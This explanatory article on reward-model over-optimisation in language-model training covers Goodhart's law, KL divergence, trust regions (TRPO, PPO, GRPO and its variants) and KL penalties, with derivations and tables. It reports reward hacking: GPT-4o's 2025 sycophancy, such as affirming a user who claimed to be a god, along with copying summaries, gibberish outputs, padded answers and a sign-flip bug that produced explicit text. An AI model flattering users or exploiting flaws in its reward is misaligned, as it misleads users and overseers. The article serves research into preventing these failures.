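# Defences against over-optimising a proxy: KL penalties, trust regions, ensemble disagreement and out-of-distribution detection

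## What over-optimisation is, and how distance between policies is measured

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising a model's score while the quality the score is meant to measure gets worse. It arises because developers of language models can rarely measure directly what they want, such as whether an answer is helpful and honest. They instead train on a proxy, which might be another neural network's output, users' ratings or automatic tests. Since 2015, researchers have developed or adapted four main defences, which either limit how far training can move the model or discount the score where it is unreliable.

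A case from April 2025 shows how this goes wrong in a product. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reprints an exchange in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model answered, "That's incredibly powerful". On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

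In a short first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how OpenAI scores responses during training. The company rates each response on several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and gives each signal a weight. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had until then held sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and the post contains no experiment that separates the effect of the new signal from that of the other changes. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought any use of thumbs-up data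 was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

The checks before launch did not help much. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and relied on the positive results. Sycophancy has persisted since then, and it is not unique to OpenAI's models. In Anthropic figures that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, and in 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

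### Policies, proxies and reward models

Mathematically, a language model is a policy $\pi$ that assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model answers by drawing one response from this distribution. Training changes the probabilities to try to raise a score, called the proxy, which in current practice usually comes from one of three sources. A reward model is a network trained on preferences between responses. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt, sometimes with a written rubric, to score or compare responses. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the response, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with a known one.

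Each of these leaves something out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review of the problem, explains that a reward model reduces context-dependent preferences to one score, a test suite checks only part of what the program should do, and a judge's verdict depends on how it interprets the rubric. The paper also notes that a single number can rank responses well for a given task. The harm occurs when the score contains errors and an optimiser is strong enough to find them.

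How the errors get into a reward model is easier to see from the way developers fit one. They show annotators a prompt with two responses and record which one the annotator prefers. They then assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, in which each response has a hidden strength and the chance of winning depends on the two strengths. Writing the strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, gives

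$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A 1-point lead gives a predicted win rate of 73 per cent, and a 2-point lead gives 88 per cent.

The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number. Training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, averaged over the recorded comparisons. The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the network scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, so the wrong ordering produces a stronger correction. Lambert notes that developers most often go through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

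The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. The scores also have no upper limit. When a response's lead grows from 5 points to 10, the predicted win rate rises only from 99.3 per cent to just under 100, so the comparisons contain almost no evidence about which lead is right. But a policy trained to maximise $r$ still gets the full 5 extra points.

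### Goodhart's law and the definition of over-optimisation

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces that wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

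Over-optimisation is a more specific claim than the adage. It means that with more optimisation against the proxy, the true score first rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Because the true score rises at first, some optimisation is worthwhile, and the practical problem is where to stop. The GPT-4o case shows the gap between proxy and goal but not the whole curve, since OpenAI published no measurements of quality during the training run. Gao and colleagues did measure such curves, using a large reward model as a stand-in for the true score.

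Why should the true score fall, when it could simply level off? Random error in the proxy cannot explain it, at least in the simplest model. Suppose the proxy equals the true score plus independent noise, both with normal distributions. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for lucky noise, and the expected gain in true score is only a fraction of the gain in proxy score:

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

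With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real, so the true score still rises. It falls only if the proxy is systematically wrong in the region that optimisation leads to. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better among the responses that annotators compared, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy trained on it will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues expected errors of this sort, outside the range of the training data, to account for most of the decline in their experiments.

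Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model scores well on its training examples but badly, by the same measure, on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model scores well on new prompts too, but the proxy producing that score is the wrong measure. Checking the reward on held-out prompts will therefore catch overfitting but miss over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues instead count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

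A policy is reward hacking when it earns a high proxy score by exploiting the proxy's errors. Lambert's examples include giving padded, confident-sounding answers and repeating rare tokens that happen to raise the score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists sycophancy and verbosity among the forms of reward hacking.

### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

Developers optimise against a proxy in two main ways. The first is reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes responses, the proxy scores them, and developers adjust the policy's weights to make higher-scoring responses more likely. They can repeat this for as long as they choose, and small changes accumulate because each step starts from where the last one ended.

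Best-of-n draws $n$ responses from the reference policy, the model as it stood before optimisation, and returns the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the model's weights unchanged but creates a new policy, because it changes how likely each response is to reach the user. Suppose one response in a hundred contains a flaw that makes the reward model mistakenly score it above every response without the flaw. The chance that at least one of $n$ draws has the flaw, and that a flawed response is therefore returned, is $1 - 0.99^n$. This is 15 per cent for $n = 16$ and 63 per cent for $n = 100$, so a flaw that was rare under the reference policy can appear in most outputs without any training.

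### KL divergence

Both methods move probability away from where the reference policy put it, and researchers need to measure how far. A small movement is desirable because, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, it implies that the model has largely kept its earlier abilities. It also tends to keep responses close to the kind on which the reward model was accurate, provided that the reward model's training data came from a model similar to the reference policy.

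The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a given prompt it is the expected log-ratio of the probabilities that the two policies give to a response:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. One nat means that the optimised policy makes its own responses $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the reference did, taking the geometric mean over those responses.

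Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the optimised policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.9 \log\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.37 \text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the two policies gives $0.5 \log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51$ nats. The answer depends on the order, which is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one.

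Penalties on language models normally put the optimised policy first in the divergence and average over the responses it produces. The divergence is therefore large when the optimised policy strongly favours responses that are improbable under the reference. If the reference gives B one chance in a thousand and the optimised policy raises that to one in two, the divergence is 2.76 nats. Dropping a response entirely can add much less. A policy that drops B in the first example and always answers A is only $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats away. In the opposite order, the same change would give an infinite divergence, because the reference still produces B and the optimised policy never does.

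Real policies have too many possible responses to compute the sum, so developers estimate it. They sample responses from the optimised policy and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, which both models output token by token.

For best-of-n there is a shortcut. Rank every response by its proxy score and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be the share of the reference policy's output that scores no higher. Under the reference policy $u$ is uniform. The best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The KL divergence is the average of its logarithm, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, and since $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$ under that density,

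$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which papers on over-optimisation had long used as an exact result, is in general only an upper bound. The derivation treats $u$ as continuous, which assumes that the reference policy never produces the same response twice. When it does, extra draws add less divergence than the formula implies. Their counterexample is again a policy with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all $n$ draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^n$, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, however large $n$ is.

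| n | Formula (nats) | Exact value with two equally likely responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.69 |

The formula is nearly exact when $n^2$ times the probability of the most likely response is much smaller than 1. Long free-form answers can come close to meeting this condition because their exact wording rarely recurs, but one-word answers do not. Beirami and colleagues assumed in their proof that no two responses share a score, and *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes how Mroueh relaxed that assumption in 2024. Newer theory, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), uses the formula as a bound.

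Best-of-n keeps the policy fairly close to its starting point because the KL divergence grows only logarithmically with n. Gao and colleagues tried up to 60,000 samples per prompt, which moved the policy about 10 nats. Reinforcement learning moved it much further in their experiments, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. Some of that movement may be unrelated to the reward, since a policy can change its wording substantially without changing its score. They concluded that KL divergence tracks the progress of one method well but cannot compare the amount of optimisation between methods, so a limit of 10 nats allows a different amount of optimisation in best-of-n than in reinforcement learning.

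The four defences act at different points in this process. Trust regions and KL penalties act on the policy. A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy from the one just before it. A KL penalty subtracts from the reward in proportion to the policy's divergence from a fixed reference, so moving away is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than the penalty. Ensembles and out-of-distribution detection act on the score. An ensemble lowers it for responses on which several scorers disagree, and out-of-distribution detection discounts it for responses unlike those the scorer learned from.

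## Trust regions: limiting each training step (2015–2017)

Trust regions are the oldest of the four defences. Researchers developed them on simulated robots and video games to stop training from collapsing when a policy changed too much in response to one batch of data.

Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, train on one batch of attempts at a time. They treat each choice within an attempt as an action taken in a state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The advantage $A(s,a)$ measures how much more reward action $a$ brings in state $s$ than the policy's average choice there. Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

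Generating attempts is slow, so developers want to take several optimisation steps on each batch. But the batch contains only states that the old policy reached, and the advantages assume that the old policy makes all the later choices. If a model learns to open its answers with a joke, but the batch contains hardly any answers that begin this way, it gives little evidence about how they should continue. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) reported in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated steps on the same batch often caused "destructively large policy updates".

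### TRPO and the improvement bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, worked out how far the old data can be trusted. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of a policy, with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. An optimiser cannot compute $J$ for a new policy without running it, so it maximises a substitute, the surrogate objective:

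$$L(\pi) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right].$$

The fraction inside the brackets reweights the old policy's actions by how likely the new policy is to take them. The states still come from the old policy, which causes the error. At $\pi = \pi_{\text{old}}$ the surrogate has the same value and gradient as $J$, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other, but the gradient alone does not determine how small the step must be.

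The 2015 paper answers this with a lower bound. Suppose that in any state the two policies would choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$. Up to the first disagreement they have passed through the same states, so the surrogate accounts for that disagreement correctly. It goes wrong only when they disagree at least twice, and the error therefore scales with $\alpha^2$. Since KL divergence is at least as large as $\alpha^2$, this gives

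$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\gamma\,\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The right-hand side equals $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$ at the old policy, so any new policy that raises the right-hand side raises $J$ by at least as much. Repeating the procedure produces a sequence of policies in which $J$ never decreases.

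In practice $C$ is far too large. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so the penalty for a step of 0.01 nats is 396 times the largest advantage, while a step of that size can raise the surrogate by at most about 14 times that advantage. Schulman and colleagues therefore kept the form of the bound but gave up its guarantee. Their algorithm, TRPO, maximises the surrogate subject to a cap $\delta$ on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over states. The trust region is the set of policies within this cap, which they set to $\delta = 0.01$ in all their experiments. Simulated robots trained with TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. An otherwise similar method with a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a cap never learned to hop or walk forwards.

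The theorem applies to whatever reward the algorithm receives. If that reward is a proxy, $J$ is the expected proxy score, and a policy can improve on $J$ at every step while getting worse on the true reward.

### PPO and clipping

TRPO needs a fairly complicated optimiser, and it does not work with some common network designs, such as those that randomly switch off units during training. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the cap with a change to the objective that takes a few lines of code. Write the probability ratio as $r_t = \pi(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, which starts at 1. PPO maximises the average of

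$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where clip replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. The authors suggested $\epsilon = 0.2$.

Take an action with advantage +1 whose probability has risen by half, so that the ratio is 1.5. The first term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the objective is 1.2. It stays at 1.2 however much further the ratio rises, which means that the gradient is zero and the optimiser gains nothing by making the action more likely still. The minimum matters when the policy has moved in the wrong direction:

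| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the probability |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

The same paper tested a second version, which penalises each update by $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the old policy and adjusts $\beta$ after each update. The algorithm halves $\beta$ if the divergence was less than two-thirds of a target value and doubles it if the divergence was more than one and a half times the target.

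Schulman and colleagues compared these versions on seven simulated robotics tasks with three runs each, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mostly because the policies scored far below random on one task. The researchers scored the policies on the same reward used in training, so the experiment measured stability and could not have detected over-optimisation.

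Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, proved that PPO's clipped objective has exactly the same gradient as a KL-penalised one in which every sample has its own coefficient. Clipping is looser than TRPO's cap, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that it does not define a formal trust region. Clipping removes the gain in the objective from pushing a ratio past the limit. The ratio can still go past it because all the actions share the same weights, so an update aimed at one changes the others.

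### How small steps add up

Even a strict cap on each step puts no cap on the total. The policies in those robotics experiments draw each action from a normal distribution, which makes the arithmetic easy. If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $m$ apart, the KL divergence between them is $m^2/2\sigma^2$. Let each update move the mean by the same distance in the same direction, at a cost of $\delta$ nats. After $n$ updates the mean has moved $n$ times as far, so the divergence from the starting policy is

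$$\frac{(nm)^2}{2\sigma^2} = n^2\delta.$$

A hundred steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction, each within TRPO's limit, end 100 nats from the start. If each step went forwards or backwards at random, the expected divergence would be only $n\delta$, or 1 nat. The difference matters because a systematic error in the proxy pushes every step the same way. For example, a reward model that overrates length will still favour longer answers at step 100.

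The roughly quadratic growth that Gao and colleagues measured in training without a KL penalty is consistent with this account, although language models are not normal distributions. They made the same assumption when they modelled repeated rounds of training, treating the square root of the KL divergence as additive.

A trust region therefore makes each update improve the proxy as intended, but it doesn't correct the proxy's errors. The region also moves with the policy, unlike a penalty on distance from a fixed reference.

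This makes one remark by Gao and colleagues puzzling. They noted that PPO, which they used for training, implicitly limits each update and so also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point. This appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty to the initial policy, and they did not know why. The observation is weak evidence, because their experiments varied the reward model, its data, the size of the policy and the explicit penalty, but left most of PPO's settings at their defaults. They warned that the result for the explicit penalty might depend heavily on such settings.

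### Clipping in GRPO and its successors

Most recent work on reasoning models uses descendants of PPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the second network that PPO uses to estimate advantages. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers to a mathematics problem is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. GRPO assigns a response's advantage to every token in it, then clips the ratio for each token as PPO does.

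The clip often has no effect because, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) explains, every ratio equals 1 while the policy being updated is still the one that wrote the responses. Clipping starts to matter only when developers reuse a batch, or split it into parts and update the policy after each part.

When clipping does act, it restricts rare tokens most. With a limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this can stall training because the policy explores less, the responses in a group become alike, and their rewards differ too little to give useful advantages. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, therefore sets the upper limit on the probability ratio further from 1 than the lower limit, a rule called Clip-Higher.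 *AgentMath* (2025) adopted this rule to learn more from improbable tokens, and also dropped the KL penalty to the reference policy.

Other variants change the limit or what happens beyond it. *SSPO* (2025) adjusts the clipping range according to how uncertain the model is about a token. It also describes the related methods DCPO, which sets the range from the token's probability, and CISPO, which lets clipped tokens keep contributing to the gradient. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) also keeps those gradients, and its method gave steadier benchmark results than CISPO. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) returns to TRPO's constraint on the average KL divergence from the old policy.

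Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, removed the clip altogether. They maximise

$$r_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\epsilon}(r_t - 1)^2,$$

which for an advantage of +1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$ peaks at a ratio of 1.2. At the ratio of 1.5 in the earlier example, PPO has no gradient, while this objective has a slope of −1.5 and brings the ratio back down. In their tests on mathematics problems, GRPO became unstable when they reused each batch about 8 times and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The new objective usually lasted longer, although two of the three sizes of base model still broke down at 16, and final accuracy was mostly similar.

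### Evidence on reward hacking

Nearly all of this work concerns exploration, stability and accuracy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) separates stability from the reward by training on random rewards, which carry no information about the answers. Clipping kept the policy close to its previous distribution but added no learning signal. In one run without clipping, accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps, but the gradients exploded around step 150 and performance fell sharply.

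Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, using either clipping or a quadratic penalty. With clipping, answers grew longer as the reward rose, while the quadratic penalty kept their length stable. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the clipped policy had a slightly higher raw win rate (18.2 against 17.1 per cent) but scored lower once the benchmark corrected for length (7.3 against 11.3). This looks like less exploitation of a known flaw in reward models, their preference for longer answers. However, the quadratic penalty also slowed optimisation, and the researchers did not compare the two policies at equal reward-model scores, so some of the gain may come from having optimised less.

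Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, made that comparison, though with image generators. These models turn noise into a picture through a series of random steps, and GRPO compares the probability of each step under the old and new policies. The researchers found that the ratios sat systematically below 1. Steps with positive advantage never reached the upper limit, so the clip restrained none of the updates that it should have. The proxy score rose while image quality fell. They then rescaled the ratios to centre them on 1 and evened out the gradients across steps. They measured quality with a gold score that combined three other reward models, set to 1.00 for the untrained model:

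| Image model and proxy task | Proxy score, faulty clip | Proxy score, repaired | Gold score, faulty clip | Gold score, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, following instructions | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, rendering text | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Flux.1-dev, following instructions | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Flux.1-dev, rendering text | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

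At almost the same proxy score, the repaired version lost less quality or none. This is the best evidence that a limit on each step can affect hacking itself, but it does not isolate the effect of the clip, because Wang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate. When they tested the components separately, correcting the average ratio considerably reduced the fall in gold score, although that correction also changes the size of the gradients. They acknowledged that a working clip cannot remove hacking that comes from the reward model's errors. On the first task in the table, the repaired policy still finished 11 per cent below the model it started from.

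## The KL penalty to a reference policy (2017–2022)

A KL penalty charges the policy throughout training for its total distance from one fixed model, which a trust region leaves unlimited.

The idea came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises a reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, published at a conference the following year, applied it to models that generate sequences. They first trained a model to imitate existing sequences and then improved it by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on music theory. The imitation model $p$ served as the prior, and the new policy $q$ maximised

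$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[r]}{c} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The constant $c$ is the amount of reward that offsets one nat of divergence. Multiplying through by $c$ gives the form that later papers use, with $\beta$ in place of $c$. In 2019 Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, with rewards based on implicit signs of what people liked in a conversation.

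### Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They trained it on four tasks: continuing a passage from a book cheerfully, continuing one with vivid physical description, and summarising news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers picked the best of four responses, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO maximised

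$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

On average, the penalty lowers the reward by $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The reference was the language model before reinforcement learning. For the two continuation tasks, the researchers had already trained that model further on a collection of books.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It encourages varied outputs, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In the continuation tasks, it also helped define the goal, because labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the reference policy to keep the text coherent and on topic.

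The researchers showed what happens without the KL penalty by training a policy on an artificial reward, the log-odds of a text being positive according to a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The policy answered every prompt they printed with nearly the same gibberish, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the classifier rated such text 99.97 per cent likely to be positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness did not keep the text readable, as the policy got the same average score with different gibberish.

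They set $\beta$ in two ways. For summaries they fixed it, at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit. But they had noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made the runs hard to compare. For the continuation tasks they therefore chose the distance, 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 for description, and let a controller find the coefficient:

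$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \text{target}}{\text{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

If the target is 10 nats and the policy has reached 11, the relative error is 0.1 and $\beta$ rises by 1 per cent. The clip limits each adjustment to 2 per cent, so $\beta$ needs at least 35 adjustments to double. The adaptive version of PPO described earlier works similarly, but its target is the size of one update, while the target here is the total distance from the reference.

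Adaptive control of the KL coefficient remained in use. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), which trained a model to write in several styles at once, tried starting coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded every run that ended more than 20 nats from the original model. In the researchers' experience, larger divergences went with repetitive reward hacking. The cut-off came from one set-up, so a different task or response length could need a different number.

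Two episodes in the 2019 experiments show how little a KL penalty can do about a wrong reward. In the first, a summarisation policy trained on 60,000 labels mostly copied, taking 71 per cent of its sentences whole from the Reddit posts and 98 per cent from the news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time on Reddit and 84 per cent on news. Copying had an advantage, since 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate. But Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers favoured copying because it was quick to check for, and that the policy had learned to exploit this shortcut. The reward model had learned from the same labellers, so nothing in the training objective indicated a problem.

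The second was a bug. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text. But it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so training kept the text fluent while pushing the model towards whatever the labellers would rate lowest. The labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep at the time and found out when training had finished.

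### Human ratings of over-optimised summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to Reddit posts with larger models and closer supervision of the labellers. Their reference was a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, and they set $\beta$ to 0.05 in both main runs. With this penalty, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for an imitation-only model about ten times larger, though some of the gain came from longer summaries.

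The team then deliberately weakened the penalty by training a range of policies, each with a different $\beta$, against an earlier version of the reward model. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimisation. As the penalty weakened further, the labellers' ratings fell while the reward model predicted continued gains, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Because people supplied the true score, the experiment is direct evidence of over-optimisation in a language model.

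Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a policy whose KL divergence from the reference was 250 nats. For a summary of about 50 tokens, that is 5 nats per token, so the policy made each of its own tokens, on a geometric average, about 150 times as likely as the reference did. It summarised a post about a man who wanted to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Many of the other samples use the same vocabulary. They describe somebody stubbornly doing something despite a reasonable compromise, and they include a row of question marks, some swearing and a misspelt plea for help. The samples still give the rough gist of the post.

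The plea for help may come from a flaw in the training data. About two-thirds of the posts were about relationships, and people often write such posts to ask for advice. The team tested their finished reward models on a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice. The smaller model scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end in 66 per cent of cases, while the larger one usually scored the original higher. The over-optimised policy was trained against an earlier reward model, so this evidence is only suggestive, but optimising against a similar mild bias would explain the fixed ending.

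Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summarising text to following a broad range of written instructions. They used human preferences to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, and again subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. Their labellers found that its answers were more appropriate than GPT-3's and followed explicit constraints more reliably.

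### The optimal policy

All these projects maximise the same objective. For a single prompt it is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The policy that maximises it has an exact formula. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

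$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives a dull answer a probability of 0.70, a good answer 0.299 and a third response 0.001. Their proxy scores are 0, 1 and 6 respectively, but the 6 is an error, and the third response deserves −1. The optimal policies are as follows.

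| $\beta$ | Dull answer | Good answer | Faulty answer | Average proxy score | Average true score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 57.7% | 40.6% | 1.7% | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 36.5% | 42.4% | 21.1% | 1.69 | 0.21 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.3% | 98.2% | 5.91 | −0.97 | 6.71 |

At $\beta = 2$, the policy has improved on both the proxy score and the true score. Reducing $\beta$ further keeps raising the proxy score, but the true score falls below its starting value. The change is abrupt because $\beta$ appears in an exponent, which multiplies the faulty answer's weight by 20 at $\beta = 2$, by 403 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 163,000 at $\beta = 0.5$.

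The formula does not use the true scores in the table, so the optimal policies would be the same if the score of 6 had been correct and the third response had been a rare and excellent answer. A developer who chose $\beta = 2$ to suppress the error would then suppress the best answer, which would reach fewer than 2 users in 100. The penalty limits both good and bad departures from the reference policy, and its value as a defence depends on large scoring errors being rarer under that policy than large real improvements.

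How much protection does rarity give? For any two responses $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a) - r(b))/\beta}.$$

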